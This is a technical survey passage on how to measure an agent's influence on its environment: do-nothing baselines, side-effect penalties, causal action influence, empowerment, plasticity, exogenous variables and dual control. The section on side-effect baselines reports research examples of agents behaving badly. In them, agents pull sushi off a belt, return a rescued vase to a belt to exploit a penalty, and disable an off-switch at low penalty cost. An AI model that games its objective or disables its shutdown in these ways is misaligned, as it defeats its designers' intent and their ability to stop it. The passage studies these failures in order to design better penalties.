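All four answers are correct, but they serve different purposes. A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot needs the comparison with no robot. A designer studying the effects of the robot's choices can compare them with idling, in which case parking has no effect by definition. Comparison with the random baseline shows whether a policy does better than aimless movement, and comparison with the usual policy shows what was lost by parking for this particular hour. An experiment meant to give all four answers needs a separate arm for each.

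The two-second difference between "no robot" and "robot present but idle" is the effect of the robot's physical presence. It is not influence, because it doesn't depend on which action the robot chooses. A robot with a flat battery can't choose an action, but it still stands in the nurse's way. "No robot" is also vague. If the hospital had never bought a robot, porters might be pushing trolleys down the corridor instead, and the walk might take longer than 20 seconds.

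The random baseline depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the robot's software contains two commands for the same left turn, picking commands at random makes the robot turn left more often, and the measured effect of parking changes even though the robot can do nothing new. The same problem affects causal action influence, a measure that averages over the actions an agent might take. In a Cartesian frame, however, the two commands would have identical rows and count as one act.

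### How an animal tells its own movements from the world's

Animals have to make such comparisons constantly, because their own movements change what their senses register. In the classic account, published in 1950, the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt distinguished reafference, sensory change that the animal's own action causes, from exafference, sensory change with an external cause. The sensation of a branch shaking in someone's hand is reafference if they are shaking it and exafference if the wind is.

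*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes experiments with a fly inside a vertically striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned its body to compensate. When the cylinder stood still and the fly turned of its own accord, the stripes swept across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex didn't appear. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which in effect swapped its eyes. After that, the fly turned the wrong way when the cylinder rotated, and when it moved by itself in a stationary cylinder, it overcompensated and began to spin.

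The standard explanation for the spinning is that the fly's nervous system uses a copy of the motor command to predict the sensory result, then subtracts the prediction from what arrives. Suppose a turn normally shifts the image by *d*. The fly expects *d* and sees *d*, so there is nothing to correct. With its head rotated, it expects *d* but sees −*d*, a difference of −2*d*. The reflex responds by turning the fly further in the direction it is already going, which increases the error. The spinning rules out the simplest explanation, that a fly switches the reflex off while it moves, because a fly with a rotated head would then turn normally.

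People seem to do something similar. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) describes experiments in which a device presses on someone's finger and the person then tries to reproduce the force with the other hand. Healthy people press too hard when they press on the finger directly, but not when they use a lever to one side, which suggests that their own touch feels weaker to them. But the nervous system sometimes treats a self-caused change as external. Hermann von Helmholtz observed that the world appears to move when a person gently presses on their eye, but not when the eye muscles move it, even though the person causes both movements.

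An agent may not need to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. Garner and Egbert simulated a two-wheeled robot that had to reach a light, using two light sensors and a network of ten artificial neurons. In three of their experiments, half of each sensor's signal came from the robot's own motor activity. The robot could have predicted this interference and subtracted it exactly, but the controllers that evolved mostly managed it through the way they moved, and some came to depend on it. The sample is narrow, because all these controllers descended from one population that a single solution had come to dominate, but it does show that a robot can do its task well without knowing which changes it caused.

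An observation can also change without a change in the environment. When the fly turns, the image on its eyes moves but the cylinder does not. Whether the turn counts as an effect on the environment again depends on the boundary between agent and environment. A modeller who puts the fly's body outside the agent, as Sutton and Barto do with a robot's motors, has to include the fly's orientation in the environment's state, so the turn changes that state.

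### An agent that can do nothing

Wilkins and Stathis wanted artificial agents to learn this distinction from experience in which the two kinds of change are always mixed. Their baseline is a special action, ∅, that means doing nothing. For an observation *x* and an action *a*, the self-caused part of the next observation is

δ(*a* | *x*) = E[*X*′(*a*) | *x*] − E[*X*′(∅) | *x*]

where *X*′(*a*) is the next observation if the agent takes action *a*. Whatever would have changed under ∅ counts as external. A single neural network learns to predict the change in the observation for each action, including ∅, and subtracting its two predictions gives δ.

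Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated settings. In the first, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and the method correctly assigned the pull of gravity to the outside world. An earlier two-legged robot, trained only on flat ground, had included gravity in its model of its own movements, and they remark that it would fall over on Mars. In the video game Freeway, the method separated the movement of the chicken, which the agent controls, from that of the passing cars. The most telling test used an agent that turns its view while standing on a rotating platform. When the two rotations cancelled, the image hardly changed, but the network still recovered both. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made the task easier.

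The method assumes that the external change is the same whatever the agent does. Pedestrians who step aside for a moving robot break this assumption, and the subtraction attributes their step to the robot. The basic version also covers only the next observation, so effects that take longer to appear need an extension that Wilkins and Stathis leave for later work.

A larger difficulty is that ∅ may not exist. Wilkins and Stathis say that someone must choose it explicitly, for instance as the action that uses the least energy. The heater controller has only "on" and "off". Suppose that on a cold day the room warms by 0.2 degrees a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.1 with it off. If "off" is the baseline, switching on causes a rise of 0.3 degrees a minute and the weather causes a fall of 0.1. If "on" is the baseline, switching off causes a fall of 0.3, and a rise of 0.2 counts as external.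 The choice of baseline changes how the temperature change is divided between the agent and external causes, but the two actions still differ by 0.3 degrees a minute. In general, changing the baseline shifts δ by the same amount for every action, so the differences between actions stay the same. Without a natural ∅, one can still say how much the effects of two actions differ, but not how much of a change the agent caused.

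Corcoll and Vicente (2020) objected that doing nothing still affects what the agent observes. Wilkins and Stathis reply that such an effect belongs to the environment by definition. Their reply is consistent, but it settles the matter by stipulation and has the drawback of attributing the parked robot's two seconds of obstruction to the corridor.

### Baselines in the work on side effects

A poor choice of baseline can also make an agent behave badly, as researchers found when they tried to build agents that avoid unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

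*r*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*) − β × *d*(*s*_*t*+1; *s*′_*t*+1)

Here *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One choice of *d*, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach other states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses attainable utility, the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which can be randomly generated.

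The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the world, but it fails in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent this. On a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible, agents with either of these two measures scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

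The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt before it falls off and breaks. Under inaction the vase breaks, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behavior with most versions of the penalty, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

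To avoid this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. The stepwise baseline would likewise penalize the parked robot once for driving into the corridor but not for standing there afterwards, whereas the inaction baseline would penalize it for every minute it stood there.

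Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step looks almost harmless, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the second. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Their solution is to follow both the action and the inaction with several steps of doing nothing, then compare the results. With this change, their agent passed all five tests. The version with a starting-state baseline blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and the version with an inaction baseline put the vase back.

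Stepwise inaction still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but concede that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds a way to adjust the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, but it still uses a designated baseline action in its account of attainable utility. For the car, someone has to decide whether that action is letting go of the wheel, braking to a stop or staying in lane.

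## Measuring which parts of the world an agent can influence

What an agent can influence depends on its situation. A robot arm can move a cup on the table beside it, but not once somebody has carried the cup to another room. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) turns this observation into a yes-or-no test. In a given situation, an agent influences a variable if the variable's next value depends statistically on the agent's action when that action is chosen purely at random.

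### The test and what it needs

Over a whole day the arm might touch anything on the table, so a diagram of every possible effect has an arrow between nearly every pair of objects. At any one moment, most of those arrows are inactive. Seitzer and colleagues prove that, in a given situation, the arrow from the action to an object is active exactly when the object's next state and the action are statistically dependent. They also prove that if this dependence appears under any way of choosing actions, it appears under every way that gives each action some chance. A single experiment with random actions is therefore enough to determine whether the arrow is active in that situation.

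Every action must have some chance of being chosen, which rules out many ordinary records, such as the log of a heater controller that never heats above 20 °C. Choosing actions at random also helps avoid mistaking other causes for the agent's influence. Suppose the residents get up at six, just when the controller starts heating, and the carbon dioxide from their breath builds up. If the model's state leaves out the residents, the electric heater will appear to produce carbon dioxide. Tossing a coin to decide when to heat would break this link. Seitzer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent sees the full state.

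They considered comparing each action with what would normally have happened, but that requires a baseline, and an action with no influence may not exist. They instead use the legal "but-for" test, under which the agent has influence if a different action would have changed the outcome. The result can look odd when the arm is next to the cup and moves away from it. The arm still counts as influencing the cup's position, because a different movement would have knocked the cup over. The test shows whether the agent is in a position to make a difference, but not whether a particular action made one.

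### Influence in bits

Causal action influence, the measure that Seitzer and colleagues derive from the test, gives the strength of the dependence for a variable *j* in situation *s*:

*C*_*j*(*s*) = I(*S*′_*j* ; *A* | *S* = *s*) = E_*a*[ *D*_KL( *P*(*S*′_*j* | *s*, *a*) ‖ *P*(*S*′_*j* | *s*) ) ]

*S*′_*j* is the variable's next value and *A* is the action. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that learning one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, to measure how far the forecast given each action is from the forecast averaged over all actions. It then averages these divergences over the actions, which Seitzer and colleagues take to be equally likely.

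Suppose the heater controller chooses "on" or "off" with equal probability, and the variable is whether the room will be above 20 °C a minute later.

| Chance of being above 20 °C after "on" | After "off" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0003 bits |

In the first row, the action completely determines which of two equally likely outcomes occurs, so learning the action provides one bit of information. In the second row, learning the action reveals nothing about the outcome. In the third, it reduces the uncertainty about the outcome from one bit to about 0.9997 bits. For small shifts, the number of bits grows with the square of the shift, so chances of 0.6 and 0.4, a shift ten times as large as in the third row, give about 0.03 bits, a hundred times as much.

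Strictly, the answer in the third row is "yes", as it would be for 0.500001 and 0.499999. A usable test needs a threshold, which Seitzer and colleagues apply, and a choice of variable. If the variable is the room's complete microstate, the starting point is known exactly, and physics is deterministic, then "on" and "off" always leave different microstates, and any pair of actions scores a full bit. With less knowledge of the starting point, the score falls sharply. In the earlier example of a number that doubles at every step, the agent's influence is only a millionth of a bit.

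When actions are chosen with equal probability, duplicate commands change the score. If the software has two names for "on" and one for "off", a random choice picks "on" two times in three, and an agent with full control scores 0.92 bits. With 99 names for "on", it scores 0.08 bits. The score stays above zero, so it still shows that the agent has some influence.

### How well the measure detects influence

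The probabilities in the formula aren't known for a real robot, so Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from experience. For each situation, the network predicts the object's next position under 64 random actions, and the program scores how much the predictions differ. They tested this in two simulations, one where an agent slides an object along a line by bumping into it and one where a robot arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen situation where the agent has influence scores higher than a randomly chosen one where it doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

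| Method | Sliding task | Pick-and-place task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next position | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Whether the arm is touching the object | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Uncertainty about an object's next position does worse than causal action influence because the position can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the agent. Causal action influence subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which removes background noise. Contact does worse partly because an agent can count as having influence over an object it isn't touching. For example, an arm one centimetre from a cup could hit it in the next step.

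The robot arm score of 0.97 measures agreement with a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step, which Seitzer and colleagues used to work out the right answers. In the sliding task, the simulation supplied the right answers. The method also needs someone to divide the world into objects beforehand, and Seitzer and colleagues report that neural networks sometimes fail to learn the link between action and object at all.

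Knowing what it can influence helps an agent learn. An arm rewarded only for its influence over an object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. When Seitzer and colleagues added this reward to an ordinary task reward, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster. In another simulation, they put the object on a table that turned by itself, so the object often moved without the agent's help. The agent learned faster there too when it gave priority to memories in which it had actually influenced the object.

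Later work has tended to follow this second use. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combine a learned causal model with a bonus for influence, and report better results than existing methods across 39 simulated control tasks. Their evidence is task performance, which can improve even if some links in the model are wrong. They also call a variable "uncontrollable" when it has no causal link to the reward, which tests relevance more than influence. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes models of single situations in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. One causal chain runs from the agent's barracks to its ranged units and then to the enemy's heavy units. Seitzer and colleagues left such indirect effects to future work because their measure covers only one step.

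### Empowerment

Most effects take more than one step. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most information that a sequence of *n* actions can carry about the state that follows:

*E*_*n*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*₁, …, *a*_*n*) of I(*A*₁, …, *A*_*n* ; *S*_*n* | *s*)

Empowerment is based on an idea from communication engineering. It is the maximum number of bits an agent could send through its actions to someone who sees only the final state. When the actions fully determine that state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

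On a cold day, the controller's room warms by 0.2 degrees in a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.1 with it off. Starting from 20 °C, the controller can choose among 1,024 sequences of actions for the next ten minutes. If we ignore the heat left in the element, the final temperature depends only on how many of those minutes the heater was on, so it has 11 possible values, from 19 to 22 °C. The controller's empowerment over ten minutes is therefore log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If the controller chose on or off by a coin toss every minute, the temperature would usually end up near the middle of the range, and the actions would carry only about 2.7 bits of information about it. Empowerment is higher because it is the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions, which also keeps duplicate commands from affecting it.

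Seitzer and colleagues point out that their measure, causal action influence, becomes one-step empowerment if one chooses the most informative action probabilities instead of equal ones. Causal action influence is therefore never larger than one-step empowerment. It is easier to compute, though, and it gives a separate value for each object, while empowerment usually covers the whole state at once.

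### Influence in both directions

Agents react to what they observe, which makes it harder to measure what they cause. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella exactly when it rained the day before. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, then over ten days the umbrella record and the rain record share nine bits of information, even though the agent has no influence on the weather.

Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, separates the two directions. From actions to observations it is

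I(*A* → *O*) = Σ_*i* I(*A*₁, …, *A*_*i* ; *O*_*i* | *O*₁, …, *O*_*i*−1)

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the latest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. The umbrella adds nothing to what yesterday's rain has revealed, so every term is zero. In the other direction, the earlier observations give nine bits about the actions. The two directions always add up to the total:

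I(*A* ; *O*) = I(*A* → *O*) + I(*O* → *A*)

In the umbrella example, 9 = 0 + 9. This conservation law dates from 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any two stretches of an interaction, such as Monday's actions and Friday's observations. The extended version controls for what happened before each stretch began, so an event on Sunday isn't mistaken for an effect of Monday's actions.

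Directed information can be used to define two properties of an agent. Empowerment is the directed information from the agent's actions to its observations, maximised over its possible policies. Plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions. It measures how much the agent's observations influence its actions, so an agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity.

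Abel and colleagues then prove that an agent's empowerment equals the plasticity of its environment, and that its plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. They define an agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment as a rule that turns a history into an observation, so the proof only has to swap the two names. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to hers. The result is nearly true by definition, but it shows that influence depends as much on the environment as on the agent, although people tend to describe it as something the agent has. For example, an agent has no influence over an environment that ignores its actions, however the agent is designed.

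The conservation law also limits how much new information and control an agent can have together. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the room at one end, the lamp goes on and off at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse gets the most new information and has no control. At the other end, the lever works every time, so the mouse learns from the lamp only what it has just done. A lamp that is either on or off can carry at most one bit per step, and any part of that bit the mouse determines is not new information to it. The limit applies to one stretch of time, so an agent can still observe first and act later. In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) derives a similar limit for any agent connected to the world through a link of limited capacity.

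An agent can have plasticity in this sense without learning. The heater controller has some plasticity because its readings determine its actions, even though its rule never changes. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting plasticity together with a separate measure of how much the agent's parameters change.

Lucas and Precup (2026) followed up on this work in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, asking what an agent would do if it tried to be as plastic as possible. They reward the agent for the information each new state gives about its next action, and they prove that repeated updating finds the highest achievable long-run total of this reward. In one test, the agent had to choose between a room where it could move freely and a room where every move took it to a random spot. It chose the random room, where it always had something new to react to. Lucas and Precup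 call the work preliminary and note that their equation doesn't exactly match the original definition.

### Variables the agent doesn't influence

An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose course does not depend on the agent's actions. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by splitting the state into *x* and *e* and requiring the transition probabilities to factor:

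*P*(*e*′, *x*′ | *e*, *x*, *a*) = *P*(*x*′ | *x*) × *P*(*e*′ | *e*, *x*, *a*)

For the heater controller, *x* could be the outdoor temperature and *e* the temperatures of the indoor air, the walls and the heating element. The next *x* depends only on the present *x*, but the next *e* may depend on everything, including *x*, since a cold day cools the room.

The rule also excludes variables that the action affects only indirectly. If the heater warms only the air in one step, and the air warms the walls in the next, the action carries no information about the walls' temperature one step later, so the one-step test detects no influence on them. But the walls' next temperature depends on the air, which the agent controls, so the rule does not count the walls as exogenous. This is correct, because the agent can warm them slowly over an afternoon.

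Dietterich and colleagues then show when an agent can leave part of its reward out of account. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts, one depending only on *x* and one that may depend on *e*, *x* and the action. Then the best achievable value is also a sum:

*V*(*e*, *x*) = *V*_exo(*x*) + *V*_end(*e*, *x*)

The agent can't change the first term, so a policy that is optimal for the second term is optimal for the whole. For example, the controller's score might include the income from solar panels that sell all their power to the grid. That income depends on the sun, so the controller can ignore it when deciding whether to heat.

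The agent still can't ignore the sun, because the best moment to heat depends on the weather. The theorem removes the exogenous part of the reward, but *x* stays in the state and *V*_end still depends on it. An exogenous variable may also account for most of an agent's reward. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network, where the number of customers with a poor connection depends heavily on where people are and what is in the news.

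The requirement that rewards add up is easy to meet, since a designer can always set the exogenous part to zero, but the theorem then holds without reducing the data needed. When the exogenous part varies widely, removing it can save a great deal of data, because the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value grows with the variance of the total reward. If the solar income has a variance of 9, the rest of the reward has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, leaving out the income cuts the number of trials by a factor of ten. But if each part has a variance of 1 and they tend to offset each other, with a covariance of −0.8, the total has a variance of only 0.4. Leaving out the income then requires two and a half times as many trials.

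To find exogenous variables in data, Dietterich and colleagues look for the largest part of the state whose next value shares almost no information with the action and the rest of the state. This again requires a threshold, here for how much shared information to allow.

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), Efroni, Foster and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which exogenous variables have no effect on the reward or on the part of the world that the agent controls. Their example is the flight of birds above somebody walking along a forest trail. The agent can ignore such variables entirely. If it controls three of 100 two-valued variables, the controllable part has eight states, compared with about 10³⁰ for the full description. Outdoor temperature would fail this definition but satisfy that of Dietterich and colleagues, so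 a claim that one can ignore "the exogenous variables" may be true in one paper and false in another. The standard business example is a shop whose stock orders don't affect demand, but Wan, Sinclair and colleagues warn in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a policy that ignores exogenous variables need not be optimal.

When the shop runs out of stock, it records its sales but not the customers who left with nothing. Demand is exogenous, but the shop's orders affect how much of it the shop records. Someone who applied the test of influence to the sales figures would wrongly conclude that ordering more increases demand.

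Wan and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any MDP with finitely many states, actions and reward values so that all its randomness is exogenous. Suppose the heater's relay sticks one time in twenty. A model can draw a random number at each step, independently of the agent, and compute the next temperature exactly from the current state, the action and that number. The number is exogenous, but the temperature still depends on the agent's actions. To judge how much the agent can influence, we therefore need to know which variables are exogenous, not just that some are.

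It is also hard to establish that a variable is exogenous. Efroni and colleagues note that this can require a prohibitive amount of data when the action's effect is small. An 80% chance of distinguishing probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at the 5% significance level requires about 10,000 trials of each action, and a difference a hundred times smaller requires about 100 million. The effect may also occur only in a situation that takes planning to reach, so the agent may have to explore before a designer can test for it.

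### Where the measures mislead

The simplest heater policy, "on below 20 °C, otherwise off", keeps a room at 20 °C that would be freezing without it. Yet every term of the directed information from its actions to its observations is exactly zero. The readings so far determine each action, so once we know them, also knowing the action doesn't help predict the next reading.

The same thing happens in the smallest example that Lucas and Precup tested, which has two states and two actions. The policy that maximised plasticity ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In the second state, one action always returns the agent to the first state and the other always leaves it where it is. The policy always takes the action that returns it. This choice determines where the agent goes, but it adds nothing to the measured empowerment because the policy never chooses otherwise.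 Information measures the effect of variation in the actions, and a deterministic policy's actions vary only when its observations do.

Randomising the agent's actions and taking the maximum in the definition of empowerment both recover the missing influence, but they measure what the agent could do rather than what it does. A controller left permanently off has the same 3.5 bits of empowerment as one that works all day. Neither figure gives the number of degrees by which a controller has warmed the room, which requires a comparison with a baseline.

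In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) formalise the difference between capacity and use for a person with a robot assistant. They prove that the person's empowerment is at least as large as the information their actual behaviour sends into the world, which is at least as large as the information an observer of what happens can gain about the person's goal. Either of the first two quantities can be large while the next is zero. For example, a person may have a great deal of control but use it in the same way whatever their goal is, so an observer learns nothing about the goal.

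Measuring influence in bits also leaves out its value. A lever that shifts an outcome's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 scores 0.0003 bits whether it controls a reading lamp or a dam. In one example, an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment prefers an interface with endless settings the person has no use for over one that would let them reach every goal they might have. Rearranging which outcome follows from which action leaves the information unchanged. Suppose the labels on a lift's ten buttons are shuffled so that none matches its floor. The choice of button still determines the floor, so the lift still offers log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but a passenger who trusts the labels always ends up on the wrong floor. In random simulated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, revealed goals and the ability to reach goals were correlated but agreed on the best state only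 about half the time.

A score can also be too low because the outcome is measured in the wrong place. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) takes the agent's own sensor readings as the outcome unless stated otherwise, and Abel and colleagues also define empowerment through observations. Effects that never return to the agent's sensors therefore count as zero. The heater's warming of the flat next door adds nothing to the score, and neither does carbon monoxide from a burner without a flue if the controller has only a thermometer. The score also falls if the thermometer drops the decimals. The 11 temperatures that the controller can reach in ten minutes then show up as 19, 20, 21 or 22, so 3.5 bits of control over the room become 2 bits of control over the reading.

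An agent's control over its observations can also exceed its control over the environment's state. A controller that could choose a stronger measuring current could raise its own reading by a quarter of a degree, which would give it control over the observation but practically none over the room. Csaky proves bounds on the difference in both directions. Control over the state can exceed control over the observations by at most the uncertainty about the state that can remain once the observations are known, and the same bound holds with state and observations exchanged.

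He also works out how much control over the room an agent can lose by choosing the option that gives it the most control over the readings. Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 for control over the readings and another for control over the room. If the difference between the two scores is the same for every option, the same option is best on both, however large the difference. If the difference varies by up to 0.3 from one option to another, choosing by the readings can lose up to 0.3 of control over the room. A thermometer that hides the same amount whatever the controller does is therefore harmless for this purpose, but one that the controller can heat can lead to a worse choice.

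## Observations that change what is observed

In reinforcement learning, an observation is a signal that reaches the agent, whereas in physics it is an interaction that can change the measuring instrument or the thing it measures. The observation function *O* does not represent such changes. To include measurement disturbance, a change in the state caused by observing it, a modeller has to treat measuring as an action in the transition probabilities *P*. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (Bukov and Marquardt, 2026), a review, does this for quantum systems, counting an agent's decision to measure as an action because it changes the environment's state.

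Acting and observing can also affect each other without any such disturbance. The table separates four cases that need different models.

| Case | Example | Where it goes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Free, passive reading | A chess program reads the board | *O* alone |
| Measurement with a cost | A lab test costs money but leaves the patient as they were | *O* and the reward |
| Dual effect: ordinary actions change how well the agent knows the state | A robot moves closer to a sign and can then read it | *P* moves the robot, and *O* is more accurate where it ends up |
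| Measurement disturbance | A thermometer warms the sample | *P* |

### Paying for a measurement

Standard learning algorithms assume free, passive reading: the next observation simply arrives, at once and at no charge. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, dropped this assumption. At each step, their agent chooses an action on the environment and also decides whether to measure the next state, which costs *c*. If it doesn't measure, it estimates the next state from a model that it learns along the way. Its aim is to maximise what they call the costed return:

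E[ Σ γ^*t* ( *R*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*) − *C*(*m*_*t*) ) ]

where *C* is *c* if the agent measures and 0 if it doesn't. On four small test problems, their program earned a higher costed return than two standard algorithms that had to pay for a measurement at every step.

Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found a flaw in that program in *Act-Then-Measure*. The program updates its estimates for "act and measure" and "act without measuring" together, from the same reward and the same next state, so the only lasting difference between them is the charge *c*. Measuring therefore always ends up looking worse, and the program eventually stops measuring. This is harmless when every action has a predictable result, but when results are random, an agent that never measures loses track of where it is.

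Krale and colleagues instead work out what each measurement is worth. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has one infection rather than another, each drug cures only its own infection, and a cure is worth 1. Without a test, the best choice is the drug for the likelier infection, which is worth 0.8 on average. With a test, the doctor always picks the right drug and gets 1 − *c*. The test is therefore worth taking if it costs no more than 0.2. In general, the measuring value is

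MV = −*c* + γ Σ_*s* *b*(*s*) [ max_*a* *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*_*b*) ]

where *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to next state *s*, *Q* is the value of an action in a state, and *a*_*b* is the action that looks best without a measurement. A measurement that would never change the agent's choice has a value of −*c*, however much the agent learns from it.

Computing this exactly is slow, so Krale and colleagues use a shortcut. The agent chooses its action as if it will learn the next state without measuring, and only then decides whether to measure, which subtracts *c* from its reward. They prove that this loses at most *c*/(1 − γ) over an infinite run, which is 2 for *c* = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The loss is greatest when one action leads to a known state and another leads to one of two states, with slightly more reward if the agent can tell which one it is in. With the shortcut,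 the agent chooses the second action and then has to measure at every step.

All these models assume that measuring does not change the state, so *P* depends on the action taken on the environment but not on the measurement. This assumption is reasonable when a test's only cost is a laboratory fee, but it fails for a biopsy that weakens the patient.

### Control that changes what the agent can know

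An agent's ordinary actions can change how much it learns even when its sensors disturb nothing. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process must steer the process towards a goal while also probing it to learn how it behaves. He called this dual control.

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse made the idea precise. The controller's estimation error at step *k* is the true state minus the best estimate from everything observed and done so far:

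*x̃*_*k* = *x*_*k* − E[ *x*_*k* | observations up to *k*, controls up to *k* − 1 ]

The control has no dual effect of order *r* if the *r*-th central moment of the error in the state estimate, given the observations, doesn't depend on past controls. The second central moment is the variance, so a controller with no dual effect of order 2 can change the state but can't change how accurately it estimates the state.

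Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example with numbers. An agent on a line can stay at position 0 or move to position 2. Before the next reading, the variance of its estimate is 2 either way. If the sensor's noise also has the same variance everywhere, both actions lead to equally good knowledge. But suppose the noise variance is 1 + *x*², so the sensor gets worse away from 0. The usual filter then gives these results, if one evaluates the noise at the predicted position:

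| Action | Noise variance | Weight on the new reading | Remaining variance | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.79 bits |
| Move to 2 | 5 | 2/7 | 1.43 | 0.24 bits |

The sensor disturbs nothing in either place, yet the agent learns about three times as much by staying.

Engineers care about the dual effect because its absence would let them use a much simpler design, a certainty-equivalent controller, which acts on its best estimate as though the estimate were true. The estimator and the controller can then be designed independently. Bar-Shalom and Tse claimed that for a process with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect.

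Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, showed that half of this claim is wrong. They found a subtle error in the proof that certainty equivalence implies the absence of a dual effect, and gave a counterexample in which the control influences the estimation error and a certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. The converse holds, and they weakened its condition so that the error needs to be independent of the controls only over a restricted class of policies, rather than over every policy the controller could follow. A dual effect is therefore a sign that a certainty-equivalent controller may be inadequate, but not proof.

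Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, propose a definition that looks at costs instead of errors. They study about the simplest model that has a dual effect:

*y* = θ*u* + *e*

Suppose the heater has a dial in place of a switch. Here *u* is the dial setting, θ is the unknown number of degrees that each unit adds, *y* is the measured rise, and *e* is noise with variance 1. If the controller's uncertainty about θ has variance *P*, then after one setting it has variance

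*P*′ = *P* / (1 + *Pu*²)

If the variance *P* starts at 0.25, a dial setting of 0 leaves it unchanged, a setting of 1 reduces it to 0.2, and a setting of 2 reduces it to 0.125. The classical condition fails because the dial setting changes how accurate the controller's estimate of the heater is.

Uncertainty can also make a controller choose a smaller setting. Suppose it wants to raise the temperature by one degree, and its best guess is θ = 1, with variance 0.25. A certainty-equivalent controller sets the dial to 1. But the expected squared error, apart from noise, is (*u* − 1)² + 0.25*u*², which is lowest at 0.8, because a larger setting also magnifies any mistake about θ. Control theorists call this caution, and it conflicts with probing, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976). Wang and colleagues exclude caution by considering only problems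 in which the certainty-equivalent setting is best for the current step. The only reason to choose a different setting is then its effect on later costs.

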